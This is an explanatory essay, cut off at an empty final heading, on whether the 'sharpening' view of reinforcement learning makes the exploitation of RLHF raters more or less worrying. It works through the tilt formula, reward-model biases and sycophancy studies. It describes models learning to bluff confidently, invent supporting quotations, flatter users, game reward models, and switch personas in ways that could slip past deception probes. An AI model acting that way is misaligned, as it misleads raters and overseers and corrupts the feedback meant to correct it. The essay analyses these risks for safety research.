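# Does the sharpening view of reinforcement learning make the exploitation of human raters more or less worrying?

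## What the sharpening view says, and how raters get exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of a language model's answers to adjust the model after it has learned to write from a large body of human text. It is a large part of why a chatbot answers a question instead of just continuing the text. But people misjudge answers, and training that makes approved answers more likely also makes wrongly approved answers more likely. How worrying this is depends on what reinforcement learning does to a model. According to the sharpening view, it mostly raises the probability of things the model already did some of the time. This can seem reassuring, because a model could then manipulate its raters only with tactics it had picked up from human text, or alarming, because the model wouldn't have to discover those tactics and a small advantage in reward may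 be enough to make them common.

Suppose a model is asked several times for the capital of Vanuatu and wrongly names Luganville (the capital is Port Vila). Sometimes it opens with "I think it's", and sometimes it states the name flatly. A hurried rater who doesn't know the answer marks the flat version higher. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a test of this kind of judgement, in which 25 people saw only the opening words of an imaginary assistant's answers to hard questions about capitals. For each answer, they chose whether to rely on it or look the matter up. They relied on flat openings nearly nine times in ten, about as often as on openings that claimed certainty, and chose to look up hedged answers about as consistently. If ratings like these supply the reward, training pushes the model to state its answer flatly whether or not it knows the capital.

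### From pretraining to reinforcement

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of text, so the resulting model continues whatever document it is given. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models complete the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output of Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pretrained, begins with George W. Bush and then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had RLHF and other later training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

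Feedback training has three steps. Developers first tune the pretrained language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between answers and train a second network, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict those choices. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the usual way of turning choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher.

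*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) uses a common version of the last step: it draws several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. Suppose the model answers the Vanuatu question eight times, always with the wrong city, twice flatly and six times with a hedge, and the reward model gives flat answers 1 and hedged answers 0. Each flat answer beats the average of the other seven (1/7) by 6/7, so the update makes it more likely. Each hedged answer falls 2/7 below the average of the others, so it becomes less likely. The method can only compare answers the model has produced, so if all eight had been hedged, each reward would have equalled the average of the others and the batch would not have pushed the model towards flat answers.

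That observation is most of the intuition behind the sharpening view, which holds that reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability on behaviours the starting model already samples. The starting model is the one from which reinforcement learning begins. Papers call it the "base" or "reference" model, and it may be purely pretrained or, as in the three-step recipe, already tuned to follow instructions. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) credits the idea to recent analyses of gains in reasoning, so the evidence for it comes largely from a field where a checker can tell right from wrong, and it is contested even there. Lambert has a looser version, the "elicitation interpretation", in which later training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours in the base model, much as a Formula 1 team spends a season improving the aerodynamics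 of a car it has already built. He does not think the changes are superficial. But the same mechanism amplifies any behaviour that scores well, whether or not it is valuable.

### Two senses of sharpening

"Sharpening" also has a narrower meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define it as any process that shifts a model towards the answers it is most certain of. The model scores its own answers without outside feedback, and in the simplest version the score is the log of the probability it gives to the whole answer. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, explain why this can help. A model may give the correct answer more probability than any single wrong one and still usually get it wrong, because the wrong answers together have more. Suppose the correct answer has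 40% and three wrong ones have 20% each. Squaring each probability and rescaling so that they sum to one raises the correct answer to 57% without any new information.

Sharpening towards an outside reward works differently, because something other than the model's own certainty determines which answers become more likely. Mittal and colleagues compared the two kinds of sharpening using the same training procedure, changing only the objective. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (a small instruction-tuned model) for answers that the starting model found likely, its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems reached 63.5% with early stopping but fell to 19.6% by the end of training, because likely answers tend to be short. Rewarding correct answers brought accuracy to about 67%, where it stayed. The dispute about raters concerns sharpening towards an outside reward, since there is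 no human rater to exploit when the model's own certainty supplies the score.

The running case can also confuse two kinds of overconfidence. A model can be overconfident in its probabilities, giving one answer 99% of the time when it is right far less often, or in its wording. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes the first kind to reinforcement learning itself, because the training concentrates probability on high-reward outputs instead of matching frequencies in data. Wording becomes more assured only if assured wording gets more reward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often favour high-confidence answers regardless of whether they are right. Only the overconfident wording counts as a tactic, meaning a recognisable way of winning approval or belief.

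### The tilt formula

Developers who train on human judgement usually do not let the model chase reward without limit. They charge it for moving away from the starting model, and they measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some fixed prompt, and π(y) for the probability after training. Then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

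the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the log of how much more likely each has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that goes from using some tactic in one answer out of 100 to using it every time, and changes in no other respect, has moved log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

With r(y) for the reward and β for the price of a nat, training seeks the π that maximises

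Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

subject to the probabilities summing to one. A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of that condition. Differentiating with respect to each π(y) and setting the result to zero gives

r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β − λ = 0.

The terms β and λ are the same for every answer, so they only affect the overall scale. Solving for π(y) and collecting them into a constant Z, which makes the total come to one, leaves the tilt formula:

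π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Each of the three quantities in the formula is something a developer can change. The first is π₀, what the starting model samples. It enters by multiplication, so an answer with no probability at the outset has none afterwards, however well it would have scored. Data filtering acts on this term, by removing examples of a tactic from the text on which the starting model learns. Then there is r, what earns reward, errors of judgement included, and reward design acts on that. The KL penalty sets β. A large β keeps the model near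 its starting point; as β shrinks, the exponential grows steeper, and in the limit, as Korbak and colleagues show, the model collapses onto the single highest-scoring answer, or the few that tie for it. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse quantity, so in their formulas a larger β means more pressure.)

Two more quantities connect the formula to tactics. The base rate, p, is the probability that the starting model uses a given tactic on a given prompt. The reward gap is the reward of answers that use the tactic minus the reward of answers that don't. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) writes the formula as a comparison between two answers. The log odds of one answer against the other after training equal the log odds before training plus the difference in their rewards divided by β. So a rare answer overtakes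 a common one when its lead in reward, divided by β, exceeds the log of how many times more likely the common answer was before training.

The formula describes an ideal endpoint that practical algorithms only approximate. It also assumes a penalty. Mittal and colleagues note that several recent training efforts drop the penalty (β = 0), mainly on tasks with checkable answers, and that interest in it has been greatest where answers cannot be checked and the reward is easier to game. Human ratings are mostly used for tasks of this second kind. When β is zero, the starting model drops out of the formula, but it still determines which answers appear in early batches and therefore which answers can be sorted by score.

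Best-of-N is the clearest example of sharpening, and it uses a reward without any training. It draws N answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it can't return anything the starting model did not sample. Shapira and colleagues show that it also reweights the starting distribution, multiplying an answer's old probability by N·q^(N − 1), where q is the answer's reward quantile (the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher). A related quantity, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For independent samples it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single answer is correct. The same formula gives the chance that a tactic with base rate p appears at least once in k samples. If the base rate is one in a thousand, a single sample will almost never contain the tactic, but a thousand samples will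 contain it at least once 63% of the time.

### Whose errors earn the reward

A model exploits its raters when it gains reward through their errors or susceptibility instead of through better work. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes exploitation measurable by separating three rewards: the true reward, such as whether an answer is correct; the human reward, which is how people with limited time judge the answer; and the proxy reward used in training, which typically comes from a reward model fitted to human choices. Exploitation shows up as approval rising faster than correctness, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues found in question answering and programming.

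There are several kinds of raters, and they err in different ways. Paid annotators follow instructions, often under time pressure, and may not know the subject they are judging. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes the hypothesis behind the Vanuatu case, that annotators are more likely to believe a statement when it sounds factual.

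End users rate answers to their own questions, so their beliefs and feelings are involved and flattery can sway their ratings. One of the reward models in the study by Wen and colleagues was trained on votes from ChatbotArena, a site where users put a prompt to two models and pick the better reply. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that a lapse in a deployed model's behaviour came from putting too much weight on short-term preference signals.

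Reward models inherit human errors and add their own. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists biases involving overconfidence and agreement with the user, as well as redundant whitespace, the position of an answer and invented supporting details. Few people would be fooled by whitespace, and Wen and colleagues argue on these grounds that exploiting a reward model is easier and less harmful than exploiting a person, since people who recognise a bad output can reject it. The tactics to worry about are those that work on both reward models and people. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, some tactics also worked on human evaluators whose judgements had played no part in the training.

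Research on hedging suggests that a reward model can turn a slight human preference into a heavy penalty. In the preference datasets examined in *Relying on the Unreliable*, annotators did not favor emphatic certainty, but they picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. A reward model trained on those data gave plain openings an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. If these are treated as Bradley–Terry scores, the plain answer would win more than 99 times in 100. The comparison is rough, because the annotators judged whole texts and the reward model scored only openings such as "I think it's". Better reward models still penalize hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark, and all five scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer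 fell by 22.6% on average when that answer was hedged.

### What a model can practically reach

Strictly, the tilt formula implies that training cannot produce an answer that has zero probability in the starting model. This rules out almost nothing, because a language model computes its probabilities with a function (the softmax) that gives nearly every string of words some chance. Nearly every manipulative message anyone could write is therefore "already in" the starting model. Li and Liu replace strict possibility with "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. They offer it as a diagnostic idea with no single way of measuring it, and they distinguish four regimes.

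In demonstration-covered elicitation, the starting model already produces the behaviour reliably, and training makes it more consistent. Asserting a claim flatly instead of hedging it looks like an example. In tail reweighting, the behaviour is rare in any single sample but appears when someone draws many. Fabricating a quotation to support a wrong answer might be an example. Training can quickly make such a behaviour common, and someone who had seen only single samples could mistake it for a new ability. Barrier-crossing discovery is harder because the behaviour depends on a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling does not produce in sequence. A deception that succeeds only after a long, consistent exchange could be an example. Reward alone is not enough for a model to learn such a behaviour; Li and Liu think it takes search, rewards for partial progress, tools or interaction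 with an environment. Finally, for unsupported behaviours, the starting model supplies no material, so training has nothing to select until new data or a different model provides some.

Li and Liu stress that the boundaries shift with the model, the sampling method, the evaluation signal and the compute budget, so the same tactic can fall in different places. For example, an auditor who draws a thousand answers has about a 1% chance of seeing a tactic with a base rate of one in 100,000, while the same tactic will appear around ten times in a training run that draws a million.

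## Why some read sharpening as a limit on manipulation

If training can only make existing behaviour more common, a model that learns to fool its raters should fool them in ways that people would recognise. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Reinforcement learning only reweights what the starting model already samples.
2. Those samples imitate human writing.
3. Any manipulation that training reinforces is therefore of a kind that people already practise on one another.
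4. People and institutions have experience in recognising and resisting manipulation of that kind.

Rater exploitation would then be a nuisance comparable to exaggerated advertising or padded CVs, which societies already police. This argument is reconstructed from writers who defend parts of it. They were mostly concerned with other dangers, such as extinction or hidden goals, and did not apply the whole argument to raters.

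The sharpening view answers a worry from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *List of Lethalities*, which *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, and Yudkowsky thinks a system that perfectly learned and maximised the reward they assign would kill them. Such a system would find whichever error produced the highest reward, but a process that only reweights samples can exploit only the errors that the starting model's answers already exploit.

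### What the argument would rule out

The argument is meant to exclude the kind of behaviour seen in systems that learn without human examples. As Marks, Lindsey and Olah note in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), networks that start from random weights can reach superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go with no human games to copy. Such a network has no human moves to reweight, so it plays whatever wins. Something similar happened in a 2017 experiment, in which researchers used human raters' judgements of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand, from scratch, to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked as if it had a grip.

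The equivalent in text would be a phrase, or a rhythm of punctuation, that makes people click "approve" for reasons nobody can explain. Language models have similar weaknesses. Marks and colleagues discuss work by Zou and colleagues, who used an optimiser to find strings of near-gibberish that made models comply with harmful requests. If people have comparable weaknesses, the reassuring reading implies that reinforcement learning won't find them, because the starting model would almost never write the text that triggers them. If a trick needs ten particular words in a row, and the starting model would choose each of them one time in a thousand, the base rate is 10^−30, and no training run draws nearly enough samples to produce the trick. This assumes that the first few words earn no reward by themselves. If they earned some, training could build up the trick in stages.

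### Support for the premises

The claim about reweighting must be about what a model can practically reach, since almost nothing is strictly impossible for it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some support, citing a finding by Ji and colleagues that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies they learned in pretraining. This is only partly comforting, since a bad habit learned in pretraining would also be hard to train out. A commenter on Alex Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* adds that the further developers can get with imitation, the less reinforcement learning they may need, and the less it is likely to change the model.

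Developers do little to enforce the premise, though. If they keep a KL penalty at all, it is usually small and fixed, according to *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book. The premise therefore has to hold mostly because of how the training itself works.

Cohen and Hutter defend the premise about imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They limit this claim to imitation learners and allow that other algorithms might be dangerous. A model trained with reinforcement learning is no longer a pure imitator, so their argument applies to it only if that training does nothing but reweight outputs the model could already produce.

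"Human writing" is also a loose description of what these models learn from. The text includes stories about scheming machines, posts by simple bots and material about earlier chatbots, which Marks and colleagues think influences how current assistants behave. If one generation of chatbots learned a new way of pleasing raters, and its conversations ended up in the pretraining text of the next, the new starting model would already be able to use it, and training would only need to make it more common.

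The premise about resistance rests on ordinary experience, and neither Cohen and Hutter nor Marks and colleagues argue for it. Readers discount advertisements, teachers check quotations, and courts let each side cross-examine the other's witnesses. In the Vanuatu case, a rater who has encountered confident bluffers before could look up the city, and the company paying the rater could require that check.

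### The persona-selection version

The most developed version of the argument is about characters. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), observe that predicting text often requires modelling the people in it. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants. Marks and colleagues call these simulated people and characters personas. In their view, post-training (the training that follows pretraining) refines one persona, "the Assistant", whose traits largely determine what a chatbot does.

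The persona account predicts that training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. One of its main examples is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code then expressed desires to harm humans in unrelated conversations. On this account, the code was evidence about who was writing it. Suppose 1% of the characters a model might be simulating are malicious, and a malicious character is three times as likely as the others to put a vulnerability in the code. Seeing the vulnerability raises the malicious share to about 3%. Malice is still rare but more common than before, as in the experiments.

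A critic in the comments under *The Persona Selection Model* objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily, because most people who write insecure code are careless and mean well. A defender replied that the training examples look deliberate, because each adds only a few lines, which always contain a vulnerability. The critic also asked for surprising predictions made in advance, which is fair here because the reassuring reading relies on the theory to predict what training will not produce.

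Evidence from inside the models is harder to dismiss. Marks and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found an internal feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so later training appears to have strengthened a feature the model already had.

Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to "look familiar to humans" and to arise from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They do not apply this idea to raters, but it easily extends to them. When a rater rewards a confident but wrong answer about Vanuatu, training favours the kinds of character who would give it, such as someone sincerely mistaken or someone bluffing, and people have dealt with both before.

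But if one narrow fault can change the Assistant's whole character, rewarding bluffs about capital cities might also make it more willing to invent a quotation. Marks and colleagues similarly predict that training a model to say it doesn't know its instructions, instead of declining to reveal them, will make the Assistant more willing to lie.

It is not clear that Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two well-known optimists about AI, hold this view. Their essay *AI is easy to control* puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, as Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). In an online comment, Belrose calls it misleading to say that training only makes an AI play a nicer character. She argues that internalising a goal means continuing to pursue it in new situations, so the question is how training generalises. Her optimism is about what training can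 instil, and it doesn't require training to be limited to behaviours the model already has.

### What familiarity makes possible

If the tactics are familiar, people can list them and check for them. A developer could write down flattery, false confidence, fabricated quotations and a few dozen others, collect human examples of each, and count how often the model uses them before and after training.

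The developer could also use probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Marks and colleagues expect the model to represent a deceptive Assistant much as it represents deceptive people, so a probe can be built from examples in human text. Anthropic already monitors probes for selected traits, including deception, in its pre-release audits. As experimental support for this approach, Marks and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, who located patterns of internal activity that produce sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate.

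These checks are only as reliable as the list and probes they use. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that representations reused from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, in which case researchers will overestimate how much of the model is familiar. They also describe a way for a chatbot to deceive without simulating a deceiver. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate Alice lying, or it might switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. A probe for lying could miss the switch, and a commenter on the post suggests testing whether it does.

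The model's repertoire also includes honest and helpful behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who found an "Assistant Axis" in the internal activity of chat models, with the Assistant at one extreme, close to helpful, professional types of people. The same axis exists in the pretrained versions of those models. Reinforcement can draw out this behaviour by the same mechanism that draws out bluffing. Suppose the starting model admits in 5% of its answers that it doesn't know Vanuatu's capital. If raters give those answers one point more than the rest, and β is 0.5, the tilt formula multiplies their odds by e², or about 7.4, and their share rises to 28%. The model can therefore become more candid without gaining a new ability, provided that raters reward candour.

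### Whether strong training leaves the characters behind

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* grants that weak reinforcement learning may look like persona selection but argues that strong reinforcement learning does not. The post imagines a model trained on text by Larry, who is rude, Bob, who is polite, and Alice, who is clever and honest. A little reinforcement might only make the model sound more like Alice. With enough reinforcement, the model moves towards any strategy that gets reward, whether or not a person would use it, and "the persona frame completely breaks". As evidence, the post cites the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which can become harder for people to read and a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer. A model that was only choosing among Larry, Bob and Alice should keep reasoning in a broadly human way.

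The post leaves open how much training it takes to reach this point. Its evidence also bears only indirectly on raters. A rater who sees only the final answer will not reward gibberish in it, so a model's reasoning can be strange even when its answer is ordinary flattery.

Marks and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They expect that massively scaling up post-training will create opportunities for goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no persona. They also say that their theory did not seem to become a weaker predictor during 2025, when developers scaled up post-training substantially. They work closely with the models, but they offer no measurement to support this impression.

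A defender of the reassuring reading can reply that if strong training produces strategies the starting model practically never samples, then the sharpening view is false of strong training. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that training only reweights existing strategies, and it leaves open whether sharpening is dangerous where it does occur. The reply is sound, but it limits the argument to training that only sharpens, so a developer who trains hard can no longer count on the reassurance.

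Some cases are hard to place on either side of that line. One commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* describes *AI 2027*, a scenario in which long training gradually distorts the Assistant's idea of honesty until convenient phrasing no longer counts as a lie. Each step is a very human rationalisation, but the final character might resemble nobody in the pretraining text.

Marks and colleagues also describe the possibility of a "router", a simple mechanism learned in post-training that selects whichever persona a user finds engaging. No single persona needs to have engagement as its goal. With raters, such a model might flatter one person and overawe the next. Each answer would be like something people write, but the manipulation would lie partly in the switching between personas, which someone reading the answers one at a time would not see. A commenter suspects that GPT-4o learned some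 of its hold on users in post-training, because pretraining text plausibly contains nothing like its more "parasitic" conversations, but nobody in the discussion tests this.

The premise about imitation is the least controversial, since pretraining trains a model to imitate text. The argument depends mostly on two other premises, that training stays within the starting model's repertoire and that human-level tactics are tolerable. Experiments can test the first of these. The second would need its own defence even if the first were true, because entirely human tactics can still fool raters, as the bluff about a capital city fooled the hurried rater.

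## Why others read sharpening as making manipulation easier to reinforce

Those who find the sharpening view alarming worry about familiar kinds of manipulation. The text a model learns from includes advertisements, op-eds, cover letters and exam answers by unprepared students. A model that imitates such text can already flatter, bluff and cite only the evidence that suits its case, so it doesn't need to discover these tactics during reinforcement learning. Some answers in the first batch will use them, and if raters score those answers even slightly higher than honest ones, the first update makes the tactics more likely.

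None of this requires the model to want approval, to have any notion of what a rater is, or to have much skill. A developer watching for new and dangerous abilities might notice nothing, because the model would only be doing more often what it did before.

### How much flattery the starting model brings

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured one tactic, sycophancy (flattering users or endorsing what they believe), in three small open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. One test describes a user's background and opinions and asks the model which of two positions it supports, so 50% agreement would be neutral. After pretraining alone, the models sided with the user 71–72% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to follow instructions from example answers, they did so 80–92% of the time. Across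 this benchmark and two others, the models' sycophancy scores after SFT were at least 92% of their scores after the next stage, preference training.

Pretrained models do not show every form of sycophancy, though. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model they tested moved towards the named option, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Some of this was repetition, since merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it. But when a user answered a correct reply with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answer. Every later version gave way more often than its pretrained ancestor, and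 the increase had already appeared after SFT. Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models gave way far more often, but their simulated users went on to claim authority, argue and cite sources.

Whether a tactic is already common when reinforcement learning begins depends on the starting model. A purely pretrained model may rarely give in to an objection that comes with no argument. But developers usually start reinforcement learning from an instruction-tuned model, which gives in often from the first batch.

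### Why nothing has to be discovered

Some behaviours would earn a high reward but almost never appear in training samples, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. This discovery barrier doesn't apply to ordinary tactics. Suppose each training step draws 8,000 answers, eight to each of 1,000 prompts, and the starting model backs up its answer with an invented quotation 1% of the time. In the Vanuatu case, this might be a made-up line from a guidebook calling Luganville the capital. About 80 of the 8,000 answers will contain such a quotation, spread over roughly 77 prompts. For each of those prompts, the algorithm can compare answers with and without a quotation. If the quotations impress raters, the first update makes them more common, so the second update has more examples to reinforce.

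A tactic with a base rate of one in a million appears about once in 125 steps. Even if the resulting update doubled that rate, the next appearance would be about 60 steps away. Meanwhile, the tactics that raters already reward would keep spreading.

*Echo Chamber* (2025) illustrates how fast a minority behaviour can take over. In one experiment, the starting model wrote 62% of its solutions to mathematics problems in the style of one training dataset and 28% in the style of another. Reinforcement learning made the 28% style dominant within the first pass through the problems. In most runs, the winning style was the one that performed best after pretraining. The starting shares did not determine which style won. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first dataset in pretraining, the starting model mixed the styles in similar proportions, but the first style won. The experiment is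 weaker evidence about manipulation than about speed, because 28% is much larger than 1% and solving problems is different from pleasing raters.

### From one answer in 100 to six in ten

The tilt formula shows how far this could go. If every answer with an invented quotation earns the same reward, and every answer without one earns the same lower reward, the formula reduces to

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap/β).

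If the quotation starts out in 1% of answers, its odds are 1 to 99. A reward gap of 5β multiplies those odds by e⁵, or about 148, which makes them 148 to 99. The quotation then appears in about 60% of answers, so a rare tactic has become the model's usual one even though the model has learned nothing new.

The result is sensitive to both the gap and the base rate:

| Base rate | Rate after training, gap = β | Gap = 5β | Gap = 10β | Gap needed to reach 50% |
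|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23% | 94% | over 99.9% | 2.2β |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% | 4.6β |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 13% | 96% | 6.9β |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 13.8β |

Li and Liu point out that such changes can look sudden. With a base rate of 1% and a gap of 3β, the tactic reaches 17%. If β is halved, the same gap is six times the new β, and the tactic reaches 80%.

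The last column of the table is less comforting than the others because a tactic with a base rate of one in a million needs only three times the reward gap of a tactic with a base rate of 1% to make up half the answers, even though it is 10,000 times rarer. Unlike the formula, practical training learns only from the answers it samples, so the protection against rare tactics comes mostly from how seldom they are sampled. Both the required reward gap and sampling give very little protection against common tactics.

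### When a tactic grows

In practice, answers that use a tactic don't all earn the same reward. Some invented quotations are clumsy and others are convincing. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general rule, which they apply to sycophancy but which holds for any behaviour. (The formulas below are converted from their inverse β.)

Let g be 1 for an answer that uses the tactic and 0 for one that doesn't, so that the average of g is the tactic's rate. Let w = exp(r/β) be the weight that the tilt formula gives an answer with reward r, and write E₀ for an average over the starting model's answers. After training, the rate is E₀[g·w]/E₀[w]. Subtracting the old rate, E₀[g], leaves

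change in rate = Cov₀(g, w)/E₀[w].

The denominator is always positive, so the covariance determines the direction. The tactic becomes more common exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, those that use it tend to have above-average weight. Because g is either 0 or 1, the formula can also take the form

change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/E₀[w],

where m₁ is the average weight of answers that use the tactic and m₀ is the average weight of the others. For the invented quotations, setting the lower reward to zero makes m₁ about 148 and m₀ equal to 1. The formula then gives a rise of 59 percentage points, which matches the jump from 1% to 60%.

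The weights are exponential, so a few very high rewards can count for more than the typical one. Imagine that half of a model's answers flatter the user and always earn 1, while the other half correct the user and earn 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time. Flattery has the higher average reward (1 against 0.5). With a β of 10, its share rises from 50% to 51%. With a β of 1, which means stronger training, its share falls to 15%, because the few corrections that earn 5 get very large weights. Shapira and colleagues use a similar example to show that stronger training can reverse the direction of change. A few pieces of flattery with very high rewards could just as easily outweigh many decent corrections.

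These extremes matter less when training is weak, meaning that β is large compared with the differences in reward. The weight exp(r/β) is then close to 1 + r/β, and the rate changes by approximately p(1 − p) times the gap in mean reward, divided by β. Whether the rate rises or falls depends only on which kind of answer has the higher mean reward, which a developer can measure before training.

Best-of-N follows a parallel rule, with reward quantiles in place of exponential weights. If q is an answer's reward quantile among the starting model's answers, then

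change in rate = N · Cov₀(g, q^(N − 1)).

Quantiles depend only on the order of the answers, so it doesn't matter how much higher one answer scores than another. If 1% of a model's answers contain an invented quotation, and those answers always score even slightly higher than the rest, the highest-scoring of 100 answers will contain one 63% of the time.

### How a rater's leaning becomes a reward gap

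The reward gap comes from raters' choices between paired answers. Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it, because raters' choices reveal little about whether they like flattery when both answers flatter the user or neither does. For each mixed pair, they take the log odds that a rater prefers the endorsement, then average these over the answers the starting model would give. If the Bradley–Terry model describes raters' choices exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, this average equals the reward gap. When the fit is only approximate, the two still have the same sign as long as the raters' leaning is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

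Even a slight preference among raters can make a manipulative tactic common. Suppose raters prefer an answer with an invented quotation 62 times in 100. The log of 62/38 is about 0.49, so the reward model scores such answers about half a point higher. If β is 0.1, half a point is 5β, which is enough to take the tactic from 1% of answers to nearly 60%. This calculation assumes that the developer uses the reward model's scores without rescaling them, and that training gets close to the optimum.

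However, flattery can win most comparisons without producing a positive gap if raters mildly prefer most flattering answers but strongly reject the worst. Suppose nine out of ten flattering answers each beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth loses 99% of the time. Flattery wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log odds are slightly negative, so the mean reward favours correction.

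Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may prefer an answer that seems supportive or saves the user's face, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the user's mistake, in which case the flattering answer looks correct. They conjecture, but do not test, that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens when chatbots are trained on their users' votes. In either case the bias is towards whatever the user believes, so a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side of a question would not cancel it out.

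More data would not cancel it either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that a reward model averages over many ratings, which shrinks independent errors with no overall direction, but a systematic shift in raters' judgement can survive and end up in the reward. According to the paper, nobody has yet measured the size of this effect in real RLHF systems.

### What reward models preferred

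Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps in three public reward models, which had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters and had learned from human comparisons. They took factual questions from standard benchmarks and added pressure from a user. Some prompts included a tentative guess ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and others challenged an answer the model had already given ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they told an instruction-tuned model to write 64 answers supporting the user's stance and 64 putting accuracy first. The reward models then scored all 128 answers.

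The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so a larger model didn't help, at least in this size range.

A model told to agree may also write in a warmer or more assertive style, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a preference for encouraging prose rather than for agreement. This makes it harder to tell exactly what the reward models score highly, but it matters less for the question of rater exploitation, since using warmth to earn a higher score for a false answer is also a way to exploit raters. A more serious limitation is that companies often use much larger reward models, trained on data that outsiders can't inspect, and these might do better or worse.

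Ordering a model to agree half the time also doesn't show what it would do without that instruction. The second experiment partly addresses this. The researchers divided the prompts by whether the reward model had favoured agreement or correction, then gave them to a different instruction-tuned model without telling it to do either. They used best-of-N to pick its highest-scoring answers. As N grew, the chosen answers endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

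This confirmation is only partly independent, because the same reward model measured the gaps and picked the winners. But the test could still have failed, since the gaps came from answers that another model had written to order, and the scores of freely written answers might have depended on something else. The researchers also compared the instruction-tuned model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, and found the latter more sycophantic.

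### When the same pressure makes a model more honest

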